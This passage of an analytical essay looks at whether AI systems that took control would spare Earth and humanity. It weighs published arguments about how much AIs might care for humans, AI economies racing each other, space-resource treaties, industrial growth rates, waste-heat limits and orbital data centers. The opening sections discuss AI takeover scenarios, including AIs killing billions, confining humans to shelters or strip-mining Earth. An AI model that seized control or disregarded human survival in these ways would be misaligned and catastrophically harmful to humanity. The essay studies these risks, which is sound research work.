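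*AGI and war* uses the same reasoning to explain why powerful countries today usually trade with weak ones. Most of the value in a modern economy comes from people, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy most of what made the country worth taking. AI workers would remove that protection by making the land worth more than the people on it. *AI rights for human safety* supports giving AIs property rights so that they have a reason to cooperate, but one of its authors said in a discussion of the paper that AIs' long-term interest in trade would depend on humans keeping an advantage in making something.

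### How little concern would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument holds for an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks few AIs would be so indifferent. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping Earth livable would slow its growth by closer to a month than a year. If so, even a very slight preference for human survival would outweigh the gain. The size of space matters here because the smaller Earth's share of the available resources, the weaker the motive an AI needs to spare it.

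Humans already spend more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year for all of humanity, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife. In a later exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, Christiano estimated that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. He thought AIs might well pick up some of this concern, since developers train them to imitate people and to seem kind.

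Soares replied that even a trillionth of an AI's resources might go to something slightly different from what humans want. He suspects that if people met a young alien civilization, they would teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes. An AI with similar feelings about humans might remake them into something it liked better. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep Earth as it is, because an AI that cared a little about humans could act on that concern in many ways that don't involve Earth.

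Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes three of those ways in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Preserving Earth's environment would take the most resources, but he expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AIs will have in the long run. Sheltering humans while industry boils the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and keeping only the digital copies might take about a trillionth, or even less.

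Sheltering humans would take far less energy than leaving Earth all its sunlight. Suppose each sheltered person needs 100 watts of food, and indoor farms turn 1% of their electricity into food. Feeding 8.2 billion people would then take 82 trillion watts, or about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth all its sunlight would take around 2,000 times as much. A slightly kind AI that was careful with its resources would have good reason to choose the shelter, in which case humans would survive but lose the planet.

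One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks even expecting the shelter is too optimistic. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about Earth might compare it with whatever else it could get with the same resources, perhaps a whole galaxy, and choose the galaxy every time.

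Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much else it could do with them. Humans often care in this way. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy could hold more happy lives. The commenter agreed that this describes people but thought it didn't fit AIs that companies train by rewarding results well. Another problem is that an AI might care slightly about billions of other things, and humans would have to compete with all of them.

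Nobody has data that could settle whether AIs would keep humans alive. Greenblatt first estimated about an 85% chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to do so, and about a 70% chance that they would have such a motive and it would be enough. These figures include outside incentives, such as aliens who might later reward an AI for sparing its makers. He later gave a 35% chance, in the comments, that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Christiano estimates that AIs would give up little by leaving Earth alone, but he still thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not to kill billions of people.

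### A month's delay for one actor and for several

One reason for Christiano's pessimism is that an AI loses much more by delaying if it is in a race. An AI with no rivals would lose little by waiting. Because the universe is expanding, ships that leave later can reach fewer galaxies. The farthest galaxies that a ship leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach are roughly 16 billion light-years away, and that distance shrinks by about one light-year each year. The reachable volume shrinks three times as fast, in proportion, as its radius, so a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of it, and a month's delay about one part in 64 billion.

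Success in a race depends on an actor's size relative to its rivals. If two equally large AI economies double every month and one delays its growth by a month to spare Earth, it will be half the other's size for as long as both have room to grow.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe a single actor loses | Size compared with a rival that didn't wait, if both double monthly | The same, if both double yearly |
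| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1 part in 2 trillion | 98% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1 part in 280 billion | 85% | 99% |
| One month | 1 part in 64 billion | 50% | 94% |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 0.02% | 50% |

Suppose the two rivals divide everything in proportion to their size when free space runs out. If one of them waits a month, its share falls from a half to a third. That loss, a sixth of everything, is about ten billion times what a single actor would lose by waiting the same month. Slight concern for humans could easily be enough to justify the smaller loss, but not the larger one.

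Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. He notes that going a couple of days faster hardly helps society as a whole but can win one side a much larger share. If each side doubled in size every month, though, a two-day delay would leave the slower side only about 4% smaller. Such a short delay would be decisive only if growth were much faster or the winner took nearly everything, as it might in a war.

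Greenblatt says a small motive to spare people would not save them in some cases, such as when there is an uncoordinated industrial race or when the AIs are impatient. The high interest rates that count against a mine on Mars could make even a patient AI behave impatiently. With monthly doubling, a company that waited a month to spare Earth would struggle to raise money, whatever its managers or AIs thought about humans. The reassuring estimates therefore apply best to an actor with no rivals or shareholders, but humans would have little hope of resisting such an actor if it turned out not to care about them.

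### Why Earth matters most at the start

How much AI populations would give up by sparing Earth also depends on when they do it. Before they have any industry in space, Earth's resources are all they have. Once industry in space is as large as industry on Earth, sparing Earth means giving up half of the total, or one doubling. Ten doublings later the share is about a thousandth, and after 30 doublings it is about a billionth. How long the share stays large depends on how fast industry in space can grow.

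Soares expects an AI to burn the biosphere, but the value of that fuel to an AI can change greatly. Burning every living thing on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, more than 30 years of humanity's current energy use. A young AI economy might find that valuable, but the Sun emits the same amount in about 50 microseconds.

Human needs are large compared with the resources available before expansion into space. At Bangladesh's population density, all 8.2 billion people would take up about 4% of Earth's land, and farms now use about a third of Earth's land. Suppose humans negotiated a permanent right to 0.01% of all the resources in use. That share of Earth's land would be an area the size of Connecticut, and nearly everyone would starve if humans had only that now. The same share of the Sun's output would be about 220,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would make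 humans very rich later.

Barnett expects AIs with goals unlike ours to prefer a settlement to a war, since both sides would lose from fighting. But humans could not get AIs to give up more than the AIs would lose in a war, because the AIs would then do better to fight. Humans could do the most damage early on, when AIs would also have the most to gain from human land. Later, AIs would have little need of Earth and humans would have little power to defend it, so AIs would lose little by either keeping or breaking a promise to leave Earth alone.

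Humans therefore can't rely on AI populations eventually having little to lose by leaving Earth alone. If they strip-mined Earth in the first two years, it would not recover in the third, when they would lose almost nothing by sparing it.

### What a rule for every rival would change

If a rule made every rival wait the same month, none would fall behind. Two AI economies that cared slightly about humans, but not enough to accept being half the other's size, could both agree to it. Together they would again lose one part in 64 billion. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail humans among the handicaps that could make good values lose a competition, and a rule that bound everyone would remove that handicap. A rival that didn't care about humans would gain nothing from the rule, but it would lose so little that the others could get its consent by giving it a little in return.

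Cheating would be tempting. Suppose everyone else doubles every 30 days, and a cheater uses Earth's resources to double every 27. After a year, the cheater would be about 2.5 times as large as an honest rival that started at the same size. Enforcers would have to act within months, while the honest rivals together were still much stronger than the cheater.

A country could cheat on a rule to protect Earth. In Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman expects some governments to offer their countries as havens for AI industry. If the United States restricted construction and the United Arab Emirates could make itself 100 times richer by allowing it, he thinks the Emirates would allow it. Other countries would then feel pressure to relax their own rules, because any that held back could fall far behind economically and militarily.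 The rule would therefore have to cover the havens from the beginning.

It would at least be easier to police than a limit on copying, because a mine or solar farm large enough to affect the race would be visible from orbit. Keeping the enforcers strong enough would be harder, and this was also the weak point of Moravec's plan. Carlsmith also warns that a power able to limit competition everywhere could become a tyranny or stop progress.

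Most current proposals for space law have aims other than protecting Earth. *How to Make the Future Better*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that one country or company could use a temporary lead to seize resources in the solar system and then dominate everyone else. It suggests treaties, bans or a requirement for multilateral approval, perhaps starting only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, Forethought proposes reading the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in a way that rules out "seizers keepers", the principle that whoever seizes resources gets to keep them.

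Starting at 1% would leave little time to negotiate. If an economy in space doubled every month while Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1% of Earth's to equal size in less than seven months. Intelsat, the satellite organization that Forethought uses as a model of successful cooperation, began with interim agreements, and its permanent ones took effect nine years later. Governments would need to settle the rules in advance and leave only the starting date open.

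Limits on claiming space resources could make things worse for Earth if nothing protected Earth itself. They would keep AI industry on Earth for longer, and Shulman expects waste heat to make the planet uninhabitable if growth continues there. A law meant to relieve Earth would need to close much of the planet to heavy industry and give every rival a secure way to build in space. It would also have to bind human landowners, who could otherwise lease their land to whichever rival paid the most.

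## How fast industry in space could grow compared with AI populations

A law that closed much of Earth to heavy industry would be easier to keep if factories in space were already growing fast enough to take over the work. Until then, the companies it restricted would press for exceptions. Whether industry fills Earth before it can expand into space depends on how fast the economies on Earth and in space can each double, and on how large Earth's economy can get before it makes the planet too hot.

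### How fast an automated economy could double

Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, based on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in products and on how growth has sped up over human history. Growth became about 67 times faster with the move from farming to industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about 12 weeks, and one as large as the earlier jump from foraging to farming would cut it to about three. The historical argument extrapolates from only two jumps, and the factory argument leaves out the power stations, mines and buildings that factories depend on, which take longer to reproduce.

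*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a fuller count. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A smelter, for example, buys ore and electricity from suppliers that have suppliers of their own. Binder adds data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together by reinvesting everything. In the simplest case, with only one kind of machine, a dollar's worth of machines might make 80 cents' worth of new ones a year after replacing worn parts, and the stock of machines would then double in about ten months.

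Binder finds that with robots and computers in place of workers, the real tables give a doubling time of about a year. This agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's work on an "industrial explosion", published at Forethought in 2025. The need for robots hardly slows growth, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy consumed half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

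Binder checks several possible obstacles to growth in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the first of the posts behind the essay. Poorer ores make little difference because mining is a small part of the economy. Construction delays matter more, since an economy that doubles in ten months forgoes more than a doubling while it waits two years for a factory. But with delays of 168 days, the time Tesla took to build its Shanghai plant, the economy would still double in little more than a year. Fuel is a bigger problem, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil. An economy that burned no fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

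*The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates a shorter doubling time, of four to eight months, without any new technology. An automated economy needs no offices, and it can use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years would soon be a negligible part of a much larger economy. It can also return to older methods that use more labor and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which is an advantage once factories can make the workers. One commenter estimated that a machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, since most industrial processes run faster at smaller sizes.

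These figures are closer to Hanson's than they look. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder calculates how long each sector takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment and everything that goes into it. Machine shops take 19 days and makers of machine tools about a month, but solar power takes 1.6 years. The whole economy can grow no faster than its slowest essential part. Binder thinks engineers could shorten solar's time by designing panels to last one year instead of 25, which would take much less material. A grid built from these panels, together with the factories that make it, might double in about two weeks. Chips or robots could then become the slowest part, which Binder finds harder to estimate.

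The first few doublings would also be slow, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

All of this concerns what machines could do. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the EA Forum thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. A commenter on part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that countries in an arms race can use any amount of industry, and compared humans to the native animals on a planet where someone is building factories. In this comparison, if the animals have something the factories need, the builder can pay them for it, trick them or push them out.

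### The heat limit on a habitable Earth

Six doublings of today's energy use would bring it to about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. To see what that does to the temperature, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a formula that amounts to

ΔT = T × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]

where T is the surface temperature without the extra heat, in kelvin, and q is the extra heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth therefore has to warm by only a quarter of a percent to get rid of 1% more heat.

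Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7 K if calculated from Earth's average temperature of 288 K, or about 0.6 K if calculated from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space. Neither number includes feedbacks such as extra water vapor in the air, which on the usual estimates would bring the eventual warming closer to 2 K. Waste heat is now only about 0.04 watts per square meter. At 1% of absorbed sunlight it would be about 2.4 watts per square meter, almost as much as the 2.7 that human greenhouse gases add today.

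There is no physical threshold at 1%, but a higher limit would allow little extra time. Two more doublings would raise the warming to about 3 K before feedbacks, and another two to about 12 K. The formula gives the temperature Earth would eventually settle at. Because the oceans take years to warm, a short overshoot would do less damage than a permanent one.

Switching to solar power would reduce the heating only somewhat. Much of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway, but Balbi and Lingam point out that dark panels also absorb light that would have been reflected back into space. If a desert reflects 30% of its sunlight and a panel reflects 5%, the panel adds 25 watts of heat to the planet for every 100 watts that arrive, and at today's efficiency it produces about 20 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant would release roughly 60 watts of heat for the same output.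 Power beamed down from satellites would all be new heat, so avoiding the limit would require moving the computers themselves off Earth.

Solar panels would also compete with crops for land before reaching the heat limit. Binder estimates that covering all of Earth's land with panels would yield about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, so generating power equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would take about a fifth of the land, an area the size of Africa. At roughly that scale, even Binder's lightweight design would need about as much copper as all known reserves contain.

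Older discussions of waste heat assumed there was plenty of time. In Do the Math's *Why Not Space?*, the physicist Tom Murphy warned that continued growth in energy use would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years, and that people should not count on escaping to space. Most of Murphy's reasons concern the needs of human bodies, such as air and food. Robots could easily build an industry in space in 400 years, but with yearly doubling they would have less than 20 years.

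*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, gives an earlier date for the boiling point. According to DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), they calculate that growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, would reach it in 67 years. The calculation seems to apply AI's growth rate to all the energy humanity uses. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year, its use alone would take about 67 years to reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

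By contrast, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) rates physical limits as very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because today's economy is so far from them. This is compatible with the heat limit, because many machines can work at temperatures that would kill every crop. Waste heat limits how much industry humans can live beside, but it does not stop industry from growing, so Earth's economy would stop at 1% only if someone enforced that limit.

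### Factories that copy themselves

Off-world industry could grow quickly only if it made most of its own equipment. A 1980 NASA summer study outlined a lunar factory that could do this, starting from a "seed" of 100 metric tons that would copy itself in about a year. The seed included 12 tons of paving robots, 4.4 tons of mining robots and 4 tons of robots for assembly and repairs. The factory would make nearly all its parts on the Moon and import the rest, which was far easier than making everything there because producing electronics takes heavy and elaborate equipment.

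Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose a lighter plan that starts with equipment too simple to copy itself. The first shipment is 7.7 tons of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots, which together use 64 kilowatts and make four kilograms of parts an hour from lunar soil. Because the first metals are of poor quality, the next set of machines weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. They compare these machines to the technology of the 1700s. Each generation then builds a better one, and by the sixth the industry makes everything it needs.

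People on Earth operate the robots at first. To cope with the signal delay, the operator works in a simulation and the robot copies the movements.

With two years per generation, the plan requires 41 tons of cargo and ends with 40,000 tons of equipment and up to 100,000 robots. A slower version requires only 12 tons and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. After that, Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. The Moon's polar ice is limited, so they would soon send a 72-ton seed on to the asteroid belt.

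The paper describes its model as very rough, and the results depend heavily on some of the inputs. The model assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, a generation could take ten years, though casting parts in molds might solve that. The industry also ends up less than a tenth as large if the solar cells work for 40% of the lunar month instead of 70%.

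*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, proposes taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The plan starts with one square kilometer of collectors, which would yield about three gigawatts so close to the Sun. A tenth of the energy goes into launching rock off the planet. Half of the rock is suitable for more collectors, which take five years to make and put in orbit. Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four. Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would take about 55 doublings from one square kilometer, so the average doubling time is just under seven months. Armstrong and Sandberg account for energy and material, but assume robots that can make every part.

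Chips are the hardest part to take for granted. Metzger and colleagues plan to import them from Earth at first, but calculate that the shipments would grow exponentially with the industry and become too expensive within a few decades. In their plan, robots build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, in the fourth generation and use them to make chips in the fifth. The first lunar chips would be cruder than Earth's. They could steer an excavator, but an AI population running on them would have to compete with AIs running on better chips.

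The weight of chips launched from Earth would not limit growth in space for a long time. An AI chip that draws a kilowatt contains about five grams of silicon. If factories in space made the panels, circuit boards and radiators, 100 tons of bare chips from Earth could use 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the power humanity uses now. Earth's chip plants could keep supplying a growing AI population in space until it became much larger than the one on Earth. How fast the plants could expand is less clear. One commenter on Binder's first post thought the difficulty of doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to an industrial explosion. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail.

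### How long Earth would be full

A simple model measures each economy by the power it uses. Earth's economy starts at 1 unit, doubles every year, and reaches its heat limit of 64 units after six years. Industry in space starts at a millionth of a unit and doubles every six months, so it takes 26 doublings, or 13 years, to reach the same size. For the seven years in between, Earth's economy is at its limit and industry in space is still too small to take much of the growth.

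In general, an industry that starts at size s and doubles every D years matches the capped economy after D × log₂(64/s) years.

| Starting size of industry in space | Its doubling time | Years until it matches the capped Earth economy | Years after Earth is full | Years until it meets a demand that keeps doubling yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A millionth | 6 months | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| A thousandth | 6 months | 8 | 2 | 10 |
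| A millionth | 1 year | 26 | 20 | Never |
| A thousandth | 1 year | 16 | 10 | Never |
| A millionth | 2 years | 52 | 46 | Never |

The last column is there because matching Earth is a generous definition of relief. If the AI population kept doubling every year, it would need about 8,000 units of power by year 13, but Earth and space together would have only 128. Most of those AIs would never run, because the price of power would rise until another copy no longer paid for itself. People would have to pay that price too. If industry in space doubled no faster than demand, it would never catch up.

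More efficient chips would ease this problem by letting the AI population keep growing on a fixed supply of power. A faster economy on Earth would make it worse. If Earth's economy doubled every month, it would reach its limit in six months. Space industry that started at a millionth the size of Earth's economy and doubled twice a year would reach that same limit more than 12 years later, a delay far longer than Hanson's whole em era.

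If Earth's energy use had Binder's slow start, taking four years to double, then two, then one year each time, it would reach the limit after ten years instead of six. That would shorten the squeeze from seven years to three, but only if industry in space did not also start slowly.

Expansion into space would probably relieve the pressure. The first row of the table starts with a space industry that uses a millionth of humanity's power, or 20 megawatts. The fifth generation of Metzger's lunar industry uses about 30 megawatts, so that row starts with a project that has already been running for about ten years. If nobody began until AI was doing most of the work on Earth, the pressure on resources held by humans would last about 17 years.

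The model also assumes that someone enforces the cap. Without an enforced cap, Earth's economy would keep doubling while industry in space caught up, and by year 13 would be using more power than the planet absorbs from the Sun. At that level of power use, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives an eventual warming of about 70 K above today's temperature, before feedbacks.

### Whether space would really double faster

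The shorter squeezes in the table require industry in space to double twice as fast as industry on Earth, and it is not obvious that space industry could grow that quickly. Robots that can build a factory from Moon dust can build one more easily on Earth, where they have iron ore, air for cooling and spare parts nearby. Space does have an advantage in power, because a solar plant in constant sunlight needs no batteries for the night and no long cables from the desert. In Binder's calculations, dropping both the batteries and 1,000 km of transmission roughly halves the time a stripped-down power system needs to double. But this helps only if growth is limited by power rather than by robots or chips.

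Long shipping times would slow the growth of industry in space. In part 3, Binder gives a formula for the growth of an economy whose products can't be used right away. By this formula, factories that would otherwise double every six months would double only every ten and a half months if everything they made had to be shipped for eight and a half months, Murphy's figure for a trip to Mars. Shipping between sites on the Moon takes hours or days and would have almost no effect. A fast-growing industry would therefore do best to stay compact, but Metzger and colleagues expect metals to come mostly from the asteroid belt and water and gases from the outer solar system.

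A head start could make up for some of this. Starting with a thousand times as much industry saves about ten doublings, or five years if each doubling takes six months. A commenter on *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* objected that later settlers would easily overtake early ones. They would if better technology let them double faster, but an early industry could receive new designs by radio and adopt them too. It would first need the equipment to build them, and Metzger's plan consists mostly of that kind of step-by-step upgrading.

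Investors might put money into space industry before Earth is full. If a dollar in lunar factories grew twice as fast as a dollar on Earth, and its owner could sell the output, they would invest heavily. Space industry would then start at far more than a millionth the size of Earth's, which would shorten an already short period of pressure on Earth's resources. If the dollar grew more slowly in space than on Earth, nobody would invest until Earth was full. The six-year head start would be lost, and an already long period of pressure would last longer.

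### What the build-up would take from Earth

Industry in space would use Earth's resources before it could substitute for them. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that landing one ton near the Moon's poles requires putting about four tons in low Earth orbit. At the weight of Metzger's first machines, landing a millionth of Earth's industry would require about 10,000 tons in orbit, or 100 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tons. Landing a thousandth would take 100,000 flights. If each flight burned 1,000 tons of methane, the fuel for all of them would contain close to 1% of the energy humanity uses in a year.

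Growing most of the equipment on the Moon avoids nearly all of that and costs very little by comparison. The same 2016 paper estimates that developing the industry and keeping a small crew beside it would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. But this route is slow, taking about 15 years to reach a thousandth of Earth's industry even if the lunar industry doubles every six months after the first decade.

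A government that did not start building industry in space early would have to buy rockets, robots and chips during the boom on Earth. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in those years, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. In an economy that doubles every year, giving up a thousandth of all equipment would set growth back by about half a day. But if equipment on the Moon cost 100 times as much as the same equipment on Earth, putting a thousandth of Earth's stock there would use up a tenth of that stock and set growth back by about eight weeks. Humans in general might gladly accept that delay to shorten the pressure on Earth's resources by five years. A country or company in a race would end up a tenth smaller than a rival that spent nothing, and the rival could also use the new sites in space.

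## Whether computing is already moving off Earth

Several companies have put AI chips in low orbit, where they hope to run data centers on sunlight that nobody owns. If building in orbit is already becoming easier than building on Earth, a growing AI population might start to leave well before land and power run out.

### What has flown

The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite on November 2, 2025. It carried one Nvidia H100, a chip found in many AI data centers, and Starcloud used it to train a small language model on the complete works of Shakespeare, according to Quartz (2026).

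Google launched its first satellite for Project Suncatcher, a research program on data centers in space, on October 1, 2026. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat they produce, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). At the end of October, Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that one of the chips had answered a query.

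China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. They have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

The AI chips on the Starcloud and Google satellites probably draw less than three kilowatts in total, while a single modern rack of AI servers draws about 120.

### What companies have announced

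SpaceX has by far the largest plan. It asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Its application described them as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power (Fortune, 2026). A few days later, in February 2026, SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it now both launches rockets and needs computing.

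The FCC approved SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). In June, SpaceX unveiled a design with 150 kilowatts of computing power and a radiator that circulates liquid (*SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers*, The News International, 2026). Despite that headline, SpaceX had not launched the satellite. A million such satellites would use 150 gigawatts, less than 1% of the power humanity uses now. That figure would have to double about 51 times to match the Sun's output.

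The license requires only one satellite by November 2033, then a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX has told investors it could start deploying as early as 2028, and Griessel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* that it might start in 2027.

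Starcloud hopes to launch 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing. It raised $250 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026). Even at Forethought's lowest cost estimate, 20 gigawatts in orbit would cost about $600 billion. Google's next step is much smaller: it plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

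Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in February 2026 that within five years the company would launch more AI computing every year than the total on Earth. He assumes that each ton of satellite can supply 100 kilowatts, so launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites generate about half that much power per ton. At 150 tons per flight, launching a million tons a year would take 18 flights a day.

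SpaceX was more cautious in a draft prospectus, where it warned that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability" (quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). US law requires such warnings and they protect companies from lawsuits, so the warning reveals little about what SpaceX's engineers expect.

### How a data center would work in orbit

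Most satellites in low orbit spend part of every circuit in Earth's shadow. Google and SpaceX plan to use dawn-dusk orbits, which follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight almost all the time. A satellite there needs few batteries, and Forethought estimates that its panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground. A 150-kilowatt satellite would need about 560 square meters of panels like Starlink's, roughly the area of two tennis courts.

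Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which the satellite can lose only by radiating it, at a rate of

P = AσT⁴

where P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the fourth power, a hot radiator can be much smaller than a cool one. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses 370 kelvin, just below the boiling point of water, which Musk says chips can tolerate. A two-sided radiator at that temperature would need about 70 square meters to cool 150 kilowatts. At 330 kelvin it would need about 110, still far less than the area of the solar panels. Real radiators would have to be somewhat larger, because they also absorb heat from Earth and the Sun.

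Weight is a bigger problem than area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so cooling 150 kilowatts with them would take more than 11 tons. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 400 and 900 kilograms. Cooling would then cost less than it does on the ground. Engineers have tested the material in prototypes, but nobody has flown such radiators at close to this size.

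Radiation gradually wears chips out, and a single particle can flip a bit and corrupt a calculation. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues fired a proton beam at one of Google's TPUs to measure the damage. They expect a shielded chip in orbit to receive about 750 rads in five years. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently even at 15,000, so gradual wear looks manageable.

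Flipped bits are more of a concern. In the tests, the chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rads, or around nine times a year in orbit. This hardly matters for a chip answering separate questions, because it would corrupt about one answer in three million. But a training run on 10,000 chips would have an undetected error every six minutes, and any of these errors might damage the chips' shared model. Google's researchers say this needs further study.

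Chips training a model together must also exchange far more data than today's satellite lasers can carry. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so Google would fly its satellites close together so each receives more of the light. One proposed cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometer of its center, some 100 to 200 meters apart. In the laboratory, Google sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short gap. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink laser, but Google wants about 10,000 gigabits per second.

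Van Berkel doubts that even this would be enough. He compares a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each linked by laser to its four or six nearest neighbors. With Starlink's lasers, the ground network could carry at least 2,900 times as much data between one half of the machines and the other. He estimates very roughly that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much, and thinks even ten years is optimistic for making it competitive. With lasers at Google's target speed, the satellite network would still be about 29 times slower. But he assumes the machines share results after every step. A method like DiLoCo, which shares them only every 500 steps, could remove most of the disadvantage if it worked for the largest models.

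The last difficulty is repair. On Earth, a technician replaces a failed chip and keeps using the power supply and cooling built for it, but in orbit that equipment goes to waste. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing every year, leaving 62% after five years. To make up for this, an operator would have to buy and launch about 40% more panels, radiators and other equipment.

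### What a kilowatt costs in orbit and on the ground

Google's researchers compared the cost of launching a power supply with the cost of buying electricity. Their example was a SpaceX Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. It therefore supplies about 140 kilowatt-years, where a kilowatt-year is one kilowatt supplied for a year. At $3,600 per kilogram, the price they used for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, the launch costs about $2.1 million, or $14,700 per kilowatt-year. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt-year for electricity.

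If launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, the cost of launch would drop to $810 per kilowatt-year, which Google's researchers treat as roughly equal to the cost of power on the ground. On their figures, launch would cost as much as the most expensive ground power at about $740 per kilogram, and as much as the cheapest at about $140.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite, which could easily be larger. A satellite that cost $1,000 per kilogram to build would add about $4,100 per kilowatt-year, more than power costs at any of the American data centers. Forethought's estimates are more complete, covering chips, buildings, cooling, satellites and repairs over five years. The table converts them to dollars per kilowatt-year.

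| Where the computing runs | Launch price per kilogram | Cost per kilowatt-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground, connected to the grid | None | $7,520 |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | None | $7,360 |
| Ground, off the grid with enough batteries to run alone | None | $8,500 |
| Orbit | $250 | $9,640 |
| Orbit, with slightly lighter equipment | $100 | $7,000 |
| Orbit, with much lighter equipment | $50 | $6,060 |

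By this estimate, computing in orbit would cost the same as computing on Earth if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram, from around $1,500 today. Every row includes $5,120 for computing hardware, which costs the same in both places. Even in the cheapest orbital case, moving off Earth would save only about a fifth of the total.

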